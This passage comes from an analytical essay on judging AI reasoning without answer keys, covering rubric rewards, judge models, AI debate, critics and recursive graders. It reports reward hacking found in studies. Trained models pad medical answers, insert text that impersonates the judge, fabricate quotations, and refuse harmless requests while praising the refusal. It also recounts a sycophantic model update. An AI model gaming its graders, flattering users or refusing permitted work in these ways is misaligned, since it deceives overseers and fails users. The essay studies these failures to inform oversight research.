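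As with intelligence reports, adding up the criteria also lets a response make up for a serious failure with easy points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this in medical advice. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on detailed checklists from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria kept out of training, which physicians wrote to judge whether a response gets the main decision right for the patient. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One was that the response should not bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

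The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, and a harmless paraphrase raised it by about the same amount.

Training on rubrics doesn't always make responses worse. In the same study, two judge models given no rubric almost always rated the trained model's creative and other writing above the untrained model's. The damage may be greatest where one decision matters much more than everything else in the response. Many arguments are like this, since good background material can't make up for a fatal error in an essay's central step.

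### Whether human experts see the decline

In these training experiments, the independent raters were also language models, and a model applied even the physicians' criteria. Models are imperfect substitutes for experts. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews above those by AI systems, while a judge model rated the human reviews far below GPT-5.2's. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), judge models generally agreed with specialists about which AI system was best, but not about the order of the others.

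The exact size of the declines is therefore uncertain. But Yang and colleagues point out that a judge with a fixed bias would consistently score too high or too low. Such a bias can't explain why the stronger judge's score rose and then fell while the training judge's score kept rising.

In machine translation, automatic scores can be compared with human ratings. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) ranked the entries in a 2025 competition by automatic scores before people had rated them. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, they warned that these scores might favour systems that write several translations and pick the one that an automatic score rates highest. One system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first on the automatic scores in all but one language pair. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared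 Task* that it did considerably worse than the top systems when annotators, mostly professionals, rated the translations. Some entrants had used one of the automatic scores as a training reward, but the gap between this system's automatic and human results doesn't alone show that its developers did.

A second automatic score isn't necessarily a good check either. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) found that choosing translations with one score also distorts related scores that weren't used to choose them.

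In 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it too eager to please users. OpenAI later said that its automated tests had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company released it even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

### Which remedies have evidence

**Better judges.** In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, training with the stronger judge reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that larger judges without a reasoning step only delayed the decline. Giving one of these judges a rubric didn't prevent it either.

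When Liu and colleagues trained models with judges that reason before scoring, the models also scored highly with the stronger model they treated as the standard. One of them did so by refusing harmless requests and adding text that praised the refusal. It scored highly with a different judge on a popular test too, where its creative writing beat the comparison model's about 90% of the time. The researchers would have concluded that training had worked if they had relied only on the scores, but they discovered the trick by reading the responses.

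A developer training a model to argue about philosophy would face the same risk. Before it was trained, the judge in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* gave high scores to many worthless critiques, even though nobody had optimised them to score well.

**Limits on optimisation.** If quality rises before it falls, a developer can try to stop at the peak. The training score keeps rising, so it won't show when that is. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no outside judge. They let the model see the rubric, collect its responses, and calculate how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. In all four main training runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the outside judges' rubric score. However, it can't reveal a flaw in the rubric, since the outside judges used the same one.

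Another common limit is a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Liu and colleagues found that this penalty didn't prevent the decline, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that it restored the quality of medical decisions only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

Penalizing padding favors shorter answers, which are easier to read, but it may leave the main fault in place. Making the medical answers 42% shorter hardly changed how well they met the physicians' criteria.

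Changing how the criteria combine helped more. The researchers put related criteria into groups and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. Under the earlier rubric for a traffic charge, a response with no evidence for its claims still got 7 out of 10. If the criteria about evidence and the strongest objection formed a group, the same response would get 4. Burgman's suggestion that no intelligence report can be excellent without excellent logic follows the same principle.

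Grouping the medical criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost quality. The full method, which also cancels a group's credit when certain failures occur, such as delaying urgent care, raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 and the checklist score from 32.1 to 35.0. But the untrained model had scored 54.1 on the physicians' criteria, so most of the loss remained.

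**Changing or hidden criteria.** Yang and colleagues randomly left out some of the criteria at each training step so that the model couldn't count on the same easy points every time. In science, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 57.4% when they left out about half the criteria, compared with 50.4% when they left out none. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change.

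Leaving out criteria works less well if several of them reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward a tidy summary and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried leaving out similar criteria together, which further improved the stronger judge's score.

Hidden criteria are useful for detecting a decline, as the physicians' criteria were. But they become a target too if a developer keeps choosing the model that scores best on them.

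The translation competition is good evidence that human raters can expose a misleading score. It doesn't show that training systems to please those raters would be safe, since the training would leave the errors that the raters miss. Fresh expert raters are more useful as an occasional check, if somebody acts on what they find.

None of these experiments tested random in-depth audits, so the case for them rests on arithmetic. Suppose an essay cites 200 sources and 20 of them don't support its claims. An auditor who checks ten at random will find at least one bad citation about two times in three. The writer can then expect to lose by padding if the penalty is more than half of what the padding would gain. If the auditor examines only one essay in ten, the penalty has to be about fourteen times the gain. Audits can catch false citations, but they can't show whether a writer who lists an objection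 has taken it seriously.

### Outcome grades have loopholes too

A forecaster who reports honest probabilities can still improve her average Brier score, where lower is better, by choosing easy questions. If she forecasts only events with a true chance of 95%, her expected score is 0.0475. An equally skilled forecaster who forecasts events with a true chance of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and so looks far less skilled.

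The organiser of a forecasting tournament can close this loophole by giving everyone the same questions, so that forecasters control only their probabilities. Setting the same essay question does much less to protect a process grade, because writers still control everything on the page. They can add sources, caveats and objections to an essay on any subject, so gaming the grade is only as hard as fooling the judge.

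## Judging reasoning that is beyond the judge's own ability

If a writer can game a process grade just by fooling the judge, the grade becomes unreliable when the writer is much more capable than the judge. But people often judge work they couldn't have done themselves. Someone who would never have found a proof may still be able to check it line by line, and anyone who knows the rules of sudoku can check a finished grid, however hard the puzzle was.

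*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a program that plays Go far better than any person. If it shows us a move, we can't tell how good the move is unless we play about as well as the program, because the move's value depends on everything that could follow. An argument in ethics is often more like that move than like a completed sudoku grid, which people can check even if they couldn't have solved it. The argument has to withstand the best objection, and a weak judge may never think of that objection.

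### Splitting the question into checkable parts

A judge who can't assess a forecast of the world's population in 2100 may still be able to assess separate claims about birth rates, life expectancy and the author's arithmetic. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification, a training method based on this idea, which builds the training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones.

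Splitting an argument among checkers can hide a fault in how its parts fit together. Suppose an argument says that people act freely whenever nobody forces them, and later that people deserve punishment for what they do freely. One checker accepts the first claim, taking "freely" to mean "without being forced". Another accepts the second, taking "freely" to mean that the person could have done otherwise. Both judgments are sensible, but the argument uses "freely" in two senses, and only someone who reads both parts can notice.

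Small mistakes also add up. If a checker judges each step of a 100-step argument correctly 99% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the checker gets every step right only about 37% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for this by stating its guarantees in terms of two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Users of the method have to supply both rates. It is hard to see how anyone could measure the first for moral arguments, since that requires knowing which claims are false.

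### Pointing the judge to a flaw

A judge who would never have noticed a flaw may recognise it once someone points it out. For example, a critic of a sorting program can name a list that it sorts wrongly, and the judge only has to run the program on that list to check.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested how much a critic helps a weaker model judge whether a stronger model's answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles are right. In one condition, the strong model only argued for its answer. In the other, it also played a critic, which said whether it agreed with the answer and argued for its view. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's marking, in points out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

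| Strong model | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) |

In the three pairs where critics helped, judges approved fewer wrong answers. The critics in these pairs were clearly better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked the critics' claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after receiving a critique and summarised the disagreement as testimony. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

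A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This helps when grading philosophy, because each round takes up an expert's time. But the critique has to give the judge something to check, rather than just another opinion that a premise is implausible. For the Aunt Dahlia argument, the judge can check the example of the historian who reports Roman beliefs.

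Critics can also be wrong. Elasky and colleagues mention earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the models sometimes invented problems. The same line of research found that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise, so it isn't clear whether critics will improve fast enough to find the flaws in those answers.

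### Letting two systems argue

If a critique may be wrong, the judge may need a critique of the critique, and so on. Irving and colleagues turned this into a game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and developers train both systems to win.

Suppose the judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of the passport, but can follow each point. The judge also doesn't have to compare every possible destination, because a debater who knew of a better one would have named it.

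In the best cases, the debate reduces a large question to a small one that the judge can check. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the prime numbers below a million. She must also give a count for each half of the range. If the two counts add up to her false total, at least one of them is wrong too, and Bob identifies a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way, then check whether that number is prime.

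The general argument uses a simplified judge, *H*, which outputs 1 when it sides with Alice. If Alice only supplies an answer *x* to a question *q*, she can win when some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1. If Bob can reply, she needs an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every reply *y*. Each further turn lets the same judge settle harder questions. With perfect debaters and enough turns, a fast but limited judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the amount of the debate the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's size.

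Irving and colleagues call these results analogies because real debaters aren't perfect and people aren't algorithms. For people, they rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a very simple experiment in which the judge, an image classifier, had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. In the debates, an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it, and 74.4% when the liar could switch digits. The debaters couldn't lie about the pixels, so the judge always had some facts to rely on.

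A lie buried in a long argument may be hard to refute. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "obfuscated arguments", in which an honest debater can only guess where the false step is, and so can't show it to the judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists other problems: the true side may need a more complicated argument, the judge may agree with whoever spoke last, and a dishonest debater can stall until the judge loses patience and goes with a first impression.

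*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that the advantage of arguing for the truth could also shrink as AI systems become more persuasive. It found that this advantage was smaller for language models than for human persuaders. In a debate, though, an equally persuasive opponent can at least reply.

Even with better debaters, moral questions would pose a further problem, because the debate may not end with anything the judge can test. The debate about primes ends with a number the judge can check, but a debate about poverty and freedom may end with the case of the missing legs. Forecasts for 2100 are difficult for another reason. A debater can win Irving and colleagues' game by refuting a single point, which suits a proof, but a long-range forecast often combines many weak pieces of evidence, and losing one hardly matters. Irving and colleagues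 suggest that debaters should state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is overstated. They also want judges to reward a debater who successfully argues that nobody can settle the question, but if that argument always wins on free will, we learn nothing from the debate.

### How well debate has worked in experiments

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could read the stories and quote from them, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, some judges questioned a single "consultant", who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

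| Judges | No help | Consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with consultants. This is encouraging for debate, because training for persuasion is roughly what a developer would do.

But the debaters may have helped mainly by supplying passages that the judges couldn't see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models as judges on nine kinds of task, including mathematics and logic. Debate generally beat consultancy, but when nothing was hidden from the judge, it gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. When the task depended on a text hidden from the judge, judges did best if they were given the text to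 read. A philosophical argument is more like the tasks with nothing hidden, since the judge can read everything the author wrote and the difficulty is in assessing it.

In this study, consultants could also choose which answer to defend. Judges found the consultants about equally convincing whether their chosen answer was right or wrong, so training on the judges' verdicts could reinforce the consultants' mistakes. Debate judges noticed wrong choices much more often, though they were also somewhat more likely to reject correct ones.

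Newer experiments have used stronger debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about ten little-known scientific and technological topics. About half of the 507 people they recruited across their experiments started with a false belief about the topic. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas talking to a single consultant made no clear difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When the researchers combined people's answers by a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

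The results for AI judges were mixed. With no beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues point out that these models had probably already learned many of the facts, so a debate could add little.

Weak judges may sometimes do better when advisers cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. With one pair of advisers, the weakest judges were 6.3% more accurate on average than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse. The weakest judges probably found it easier to check an agreed line of reasoning than to choose between two clever opponents. However, if both advisers make the same mistake, they will agree on it.

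These experiments used debaters that had not been trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker judge model. In one version, the model only wrote solutions. In the other, it also learned to act as a critic, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

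| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge | 72.6% |
| Weak judge who also reads a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The difference in best accuracy is small, but without a critic, accuracy fell as training continued, even though the judge's scores kept rising. The model learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters most when there is no answer key, because a developer then can't tell when to stop training.

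In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it also prevented the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and the judge often accepted them as real. Letting the solver reply recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the solver resorted to capital letters and accusations.

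In all these experiments, the researchers measured success against answers that they knew and the judge didn't. Even *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. The results are evidence that a judge can reach an answer someone else already knows. If a debate about the moral status of animals changed many judges' minds, we wouldn't know whether it had corrected or misled them. According to the 2026 training study, a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when there is no objective answer.

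### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog proposes using weaker judges to develop AI systems that are better at philosophy than people. This "escalating ladder" works as follows:

1. Human philosophers design tests and grade AI systems on competence, not agreement.
2. Developers use the grades to improve the systems until they are somewhat better philosophers than the people who graded them.
3. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

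Machine-learning researchers have suggested similar structures before. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes recursive reward modelling, in which models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and increasingly capable reward models help train increasingly capable systems. The ladder applies this idea to a subject with no answer key. (The same essay also describes Carl Shulman's plan to select ways of reasoning by their success on checkable questions.)

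The ladder depends on the premise that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog argues that it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. A commenter on the website of Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, asked why we should believe the premise and said it was "not at all obvious".

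People can sometimes recognize good reasoning that they could not have produced. Many can see why a famous thought experiment is a problem for a theory, for example, even though they could never have invented it. But most readers of Parfit already know his reputation, which rests on decades of discussion by other philosophers. A better test of their own judgment would be whether they could pick out his work from a pile of anonymous papers.

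The ladder also requires more than the Parfit example supports. You may be able to recognise that Parfit is a better philosopher than you are, but training a system to surpass you requires choosing between two pieces of work that are both better than yours. Irving and colleagues note that an amateur can get a good idea of which of two professional Go players is stronger by watching them play a game. The amateur can't judge the moves but can count the score at the end, and a philosophical disagreement produces no such score.

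The evidence from forecasting is discouraging. People who rated explanations of forecasts had trouble at the top of the scale, where the ladder depends on good graders. Philosophy might be different, and leading philosophers could help test this by planting subtle errors in sound arguments. If less able philosophers could find the errors, or at least recognise them when a critic pointed them out, the premise would look more plausible.

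Bentham's Bulldog accepts that recognising good reasoning might, at some level, stop being easier than producing it, but would find it surprising if this happened abruptly. The advantage could also shrink gradually, with each generation a little worse than the last at judging its successor. Nobody would then notice a particular step at which the judging failed.

### How grading errors build up

Suppose the first philosophers give slightly too much credit for elaborate distinctions. The systems they train share this bias and grade the next generation. Whether the error grows depends on how later mistakes relate to earlier ones.

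Suppose each generation inherits the standard of the one before and adds an error of one mark. If each error is equally likely to be too generous or too harsh, independently of the others, the errors partly cancel, and the typical total error after *n* generations is √*n* marks. If every generation errs in the same direction, the total error is *n* marks. More generally, if the errors of any two generations have a correlation of *r*, the typical total error is √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*) marks.

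| Generations | Independent errors (*r* = 0) | Partly shared (*r* = 0.5) | Fully shared (*r* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 6.7 | 9 |
| 25 | 5 | 18.0 | 25 |

Using more graders reduces only the independent part of the error. If each generation averaged the standards of four graders whose errors were unrelated, the typical error after 25 generations would fall from 5 marks to 2.5. If all four graders made the same error, the error after 25 generations would still be 25 marks.

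Shared errors seem more likely on a ladder, where each generation of systems grades the next. The systems would probably learn from much the same human writing, and each generation would learn its standards from the last. Training also favours whatever the graders overrate, so a system that exploits their bias towards drawing distinctions gets better marks and then passes that bias on to the next generation.

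Carro and colleagues saw a related problem when AI judges discussed a debate before giving a final answer. They gave some judges true background beliefs and others false ones. In panels of seven copies of one model, outnumbered judges with true beliefs gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those with false beliefs gave up a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% but didn't improve accuracy in the panels of copies. Each judge in the mixed panels also had a different personal background, so the variety of models may not fully explain the difference.

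### When equally good reasoners disagree

Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different AI systems as graders and trusting them where they agree. How much their agreement should raise our confidence depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose two systems each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so an answer they agree on has an 84% chance of being right. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 70%.

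The systems may also never agree, just as the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian might not. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that sufficient competence would resolve the disagreement, just as some level of competence in biology is enough to see that the theory of evolution is true. But biologists could compare the theory with fossils and living species, as well as using skill in argument. A biologist who reasoned well from false assumptions would eventually have run into evidence against those assumptions.

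The essay also argues that if philosophy were only a matter of formal skill, it would be hard to explain how people know as much philosophy as they do, since many mistaken views are consistent. That is a good reason to think some people have more than formal skill, perhaps better starting intuitions. However, the ladder's graders are supposed to judge competence and stay as neutral as they can about conclusions, so a system that argues superbly from mistaken intuitions would get the same marks as one that argues equally well from correct ones. If graders marked down intuitions they considered mistaken, they would be grading agreement, and each generation would inherit the graders' moral views along with their standards of argument.

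## Testing a method on checkable questions and trusting it on others

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-run effects of AI, has suggested that developers test different ways of reasoning on questions people can check, then rely on the best ones for questions nobody can check. On the escalating ladder, by contrast, nobody compares a grader's marks with known answers. Reliabilists, who hold that an intellectual virtue must tend to produce true beliefs, would look for virtues in much the same way as Shulman. However, a method that works for physics or for predicting next year's elections may not work for ethics.

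### Shulman's plan

Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is arguably the most promising way to get AI systems to do good philosophy. Developers would first train several systems far more capable than any person, each under a different "epistemic constitution", or set of rules for reasoning. The constitutions might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions and how they balance simplicity against fit with the data. Developers would then compare the systems on mathematics, science and forecasting, and ask the best performers philosophical questions.

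In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman says developers can already write rules in plain English and have a model judge whether an answer follows them. The rules could be principles of good reasoning, such as stating a hypothesis before seeing the data, or considering whether an argument would still seem convincing if it favoured the other political party. Researchers could measure how each rule affects accuracy on questions with known answers.

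Human scientists have already tried some rules like these. Shulman says that if other researchers repeated the studies in prestigious journals, they might get the same result for only about half of them. One cause is that scientists decide how to present their data after looking at them. Under a format called Registered Reports, a journal accepts a study based on its plan and commits to publishing the results, whatever they are. Shulman says these studies replicate about as well as claimed. A judge can check whether a study followed its plan without knowing whether its conclusion is true, so this check grades the process. The replications are evidence that studies that pass it are more likely to have true conclusions.

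Shulman would also train an AI system to deceive its judge while obeying the rules. If even a very capable system can't convince a weaker judge of a falsehood, the rules are hard to abuse. This test also requires questions with known answers, since somebody has to know which claims were false.

He expects good rules to help with moral disputes too, because these often include factual claims. Opponents of letting women into a profession used to argue that women didn't want to enter it, but if that were true, the ban would have been pointless. Better reasoning can expose the flaw in such an argument. But people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about what matters, and the rules have no track record on that part of the dispute.

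### What a good record is worth

Suppose method A is right on 90% of checkable yes-or-no questions and method B on 70%. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that these accuracies carry over to moral questions, and that otherwise both methods are right half the time. A's expected accuracy on moral questions is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70%, and B's is 60%.

| Chance that the records carry over | Expected accuracy of A | Expected accuracy of B |
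|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 52% |
| 50% | 70% | 60% |
| 90% | 86% | 68% |

A is the better choice in every row, so the record is a good reason to prefer A to B, but not to be 90% confident in A's moral answers.

Testing A on more checkable questions wouldn't raise the 50%. If A answers another 10,000 and gets 9,000 right, we know its accuracy on such questions more precisely, but we would expect that result whether or not its record carries over to ethics. Success in a new field might be a little more evidence that it does. If people developed A for mathematics and it then also worked for forecasting and history, it has already carried over twice. How much this supports trusting A on ethics depends on how closely ethics resembles those fields, and people disagree about that.

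A's lead also depends on how accurate it is when its record doesn't carry over. Suppose A always prefers the simplest theory, which works well in physics, but the truth about ethics is complicated. A might then be right on only 20% of moral questions instead of 50%. Its expected accuracy would fall to 55%, below B's 60%.

### Whether philosophy needs its own methods

Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the right way to reason may differ between checkable and uncheckable questions. Reasoning well about checkable ones could mostly mean finding simple theories that fit the data, while philosophy might require something else.

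The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks philosophy is much less unusual than this suggests. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes his view that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and is no more different from the other sciences than they are from one another. Theoretical physics, for example, may be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. He also thinks philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of people. If he is right, AI systems that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy too.

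The post's author still thinks Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about philosophical method since 2010, is more likely to be right. Wei Dai points out that we understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that people seem to make progress in the two in different ways. It would therefore be suspicious if the same AI methods happened to work equally well for both.

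Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) describes philosophy as what we do with questions we have no established method for answering. In mathematics, a proof can end a dispute, but Wei Dai compares philosophy to a computer that can change its output at any time. The computer may eventually settle on the right answer, but it never signals that it has finished, so a reader can't tell whether the current output will change.

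The essay also divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in response to past ideas. A judge model trained on people's ratings of arguments learns to imitate only the evaluating. A developer could then search for the arguments that the model rates highest. Wei Dai thinks this might work, but he sees no reason to be confident that leaving out the other two activities would be safe. Those two activities are hard to learn from data because people rarely have new philosophical ideas and nobody can observe how a philosopher's way of thinking changes.

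A system might forecast very well when other people write the questions and still fail to notice that a moral question rests on a confusion. Testing it on checkable questions could easily miss this failure.

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Wei Dai compares philosophy with drawing hands, which image generators were then notoriously bad at. Anyone can see when a hand has six fingers, anatomists understand hands, and developers can take more photographs of them. Philosophy offers none of this help. Wei Dai later added that AI-generated hands had become much better, as one would expect when people can see each failure immediately.

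Even if Williamson is right about the methods, they may be less reliable in philosophy, because philosophers can rarely run an experiment like the one that helped end belief in the aether. His view is therefore a good reason to expect AI systems to do philosophy as well as people do, but a weaker reason to expect them to get the answers right.

### Starting intuitions

Good reasoning from mistaken intuitions may only make a person's mistakes more consistent. Suppose two AI systems differ only in that one considers breaking a promise wrong in itself, while the other considers it wrong only when it does harm. They will have the same record in physics and mathematics, because no question there depends on this difference, so testing them on those subjects gives no reason to trust one over the other about promises.

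Testing on checkable questions could favour the wrong constitution. Quantum mechanics conflicts with most people's intuitions about how objects behave, so a system that gives intuitions little weight may do well in physics. In ethics, the same system might dismiss the intuition that pointless pain is bad, and then have very little left to reason from.

Bentham's Bulldog hopes that very capable systems would start from better intuitions than ours because they would lack our usual biases. For example, people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it. This is plausible for biases we can identify independently. We know that people neglect scale because we can compare their reactions with the numbers. But moral philosophers disagree about whether the intuition about promises is a bias or an insight.

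Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if this plan can't assure us that AI systems have the right answers, it is hard to see what could. A commenter on Forethought's website replied that we don't have to simply extrapolate from the checkable fields, because if ethics differs from them, we can think carefully about the difference and adjust for it. Bentham's Bulldog then suggested adding philosophical cases where we are confident of the answer but can't check it. The commenter thought this was an improvement, but pointed out that we can also ask whether a system's basic norms of reasoning seem plausible in their own right.

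Both suggestions would help rule out bad systems. If a constitution leads to the conclusion that pointless agony is fine, developers have good reason to reject it. But the cases everyone is confident about are the least useful for deciding between serious moral theories, since Kantians and utilitarians mostly agree on them. People can also be confident and wrong. In many past societies, a panel of respected thinkers would have listed the permissibility of slavery as a settled case. Judging the norms directly requires no such list, but somebody still has to decide which norms are plausible, and the diligent crank's community considers its own norms plausible.

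### Which method the test was testing

Suppose Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree outside. We could say she formed this belief by sight, by sight in bright light, or by judging a tree from the shape of its leaves. Each description is accurate, and each names a process with its own success rate. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman used this example in 1998 to argue that reliabilists can't say whether Smith's belief came from a reliable process until they say which description counts. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

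Shulman's plan faces the same problem. Suppose the winning system argues that farming shrimp is wrong because shrimp resemble other animals that feel pain. The success rates below are invented.

| Description of the reasoning | Success rate where people can check |
|---|---|
| Anything this system concludes | 90% |
| An argument by analogy | 75% |
| An argument by analogy between animal species | 60% |
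| An argument by analogy about what is morally wrong | Unknown |

The last description comes closest to what matters about the argument, but nobody can measure how often arguments that fit it succeed. The same is true of any description that includes the feature that makes a question uncheckable. A tester has to use a broader description and assume that the omitted feature makes no difference. The 50% in the earlier example depends on the same assumption.

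A description of a method can also be too narrow. A "method" that consists of the correct answers to all the test questions has a perfect record but is useless for any other question. Shulman wants the rules to be as few and as simple as possible so that nobody can "gerrymander" them in this way. His extreme example is an enormous file listing what to conclude in every situation.

Requiring a simple method rules out that file but leaves many candidates. "Prefer simple theories" and "prefer simple theories when you have plenty of data" are both short rules that could do equally well in physics. They may lead to different conclusions in ethics, where it isn't clear what would count as data. Developers can at least write down the rules before the test, so that nobody picks a flattering description afterwards. They would still need to check that the system follows the same rules when it reasons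 about ethics.

### If there is no neutral standard

The example of methods A and B assumed that moral questions have right answers. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that some don't. He describes a lot of philosophy as working out how to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. A philosopher proposes a principle, compares it with intuitions about particular cases, and revises both until they fit together as well as possible.

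Suppose someone asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be several ways to extend our existing moral practices to this case that give different verdicts, and perhaps none is objectively correct. We may still care about one of them because it is ours, even if we can't say exactly what it is.

That is why Carlsmith writes about "human-like" philosophy instead of correct philosophy. He thinks alien species would plausibly arrive at similar ways of judging whether a new technology is safe, because some ways of reasoning predict accidents better than others, but they might not arrive at similar ways of doing ethics. If they didn't, teaching an AI system ethics would be less like teaching it physics and more like bringing it up in a particular culture, and a good record in physics would be little evidence that it had absorbed that culture.

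Bentham's Bulldog argues that the task would be easier if moral truth depends on what we would value under ideal conditions, because an AI system could find out what we would value and people could verify it. This is only partly convincing, because we can observe what people think after a month of reflection but not after ideal reflection. Carlsmith also notes that different people might reflect in different ways and endorse different results.

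In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai says that human philosophers disagree so much that many of their methods must be wrong. A developer who wants human-like philosophy would therefore have to impose one tradition on everyone, reproduce the whole range of traditions, or find some compromise. Wei Dai considers none of these options attractive.

Carlsmith still sees a use for training on checkable subjects. Philosophy draws on logic, the calibration of good forecasters and the analytical skills of lawyers, and developers can train some of these abilities where answers are available. This seems right whether or not ethics has objective answers, since hardly any tradition values accidental self-contradiction in an argument.

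### Answers that arrive late and answers from the past

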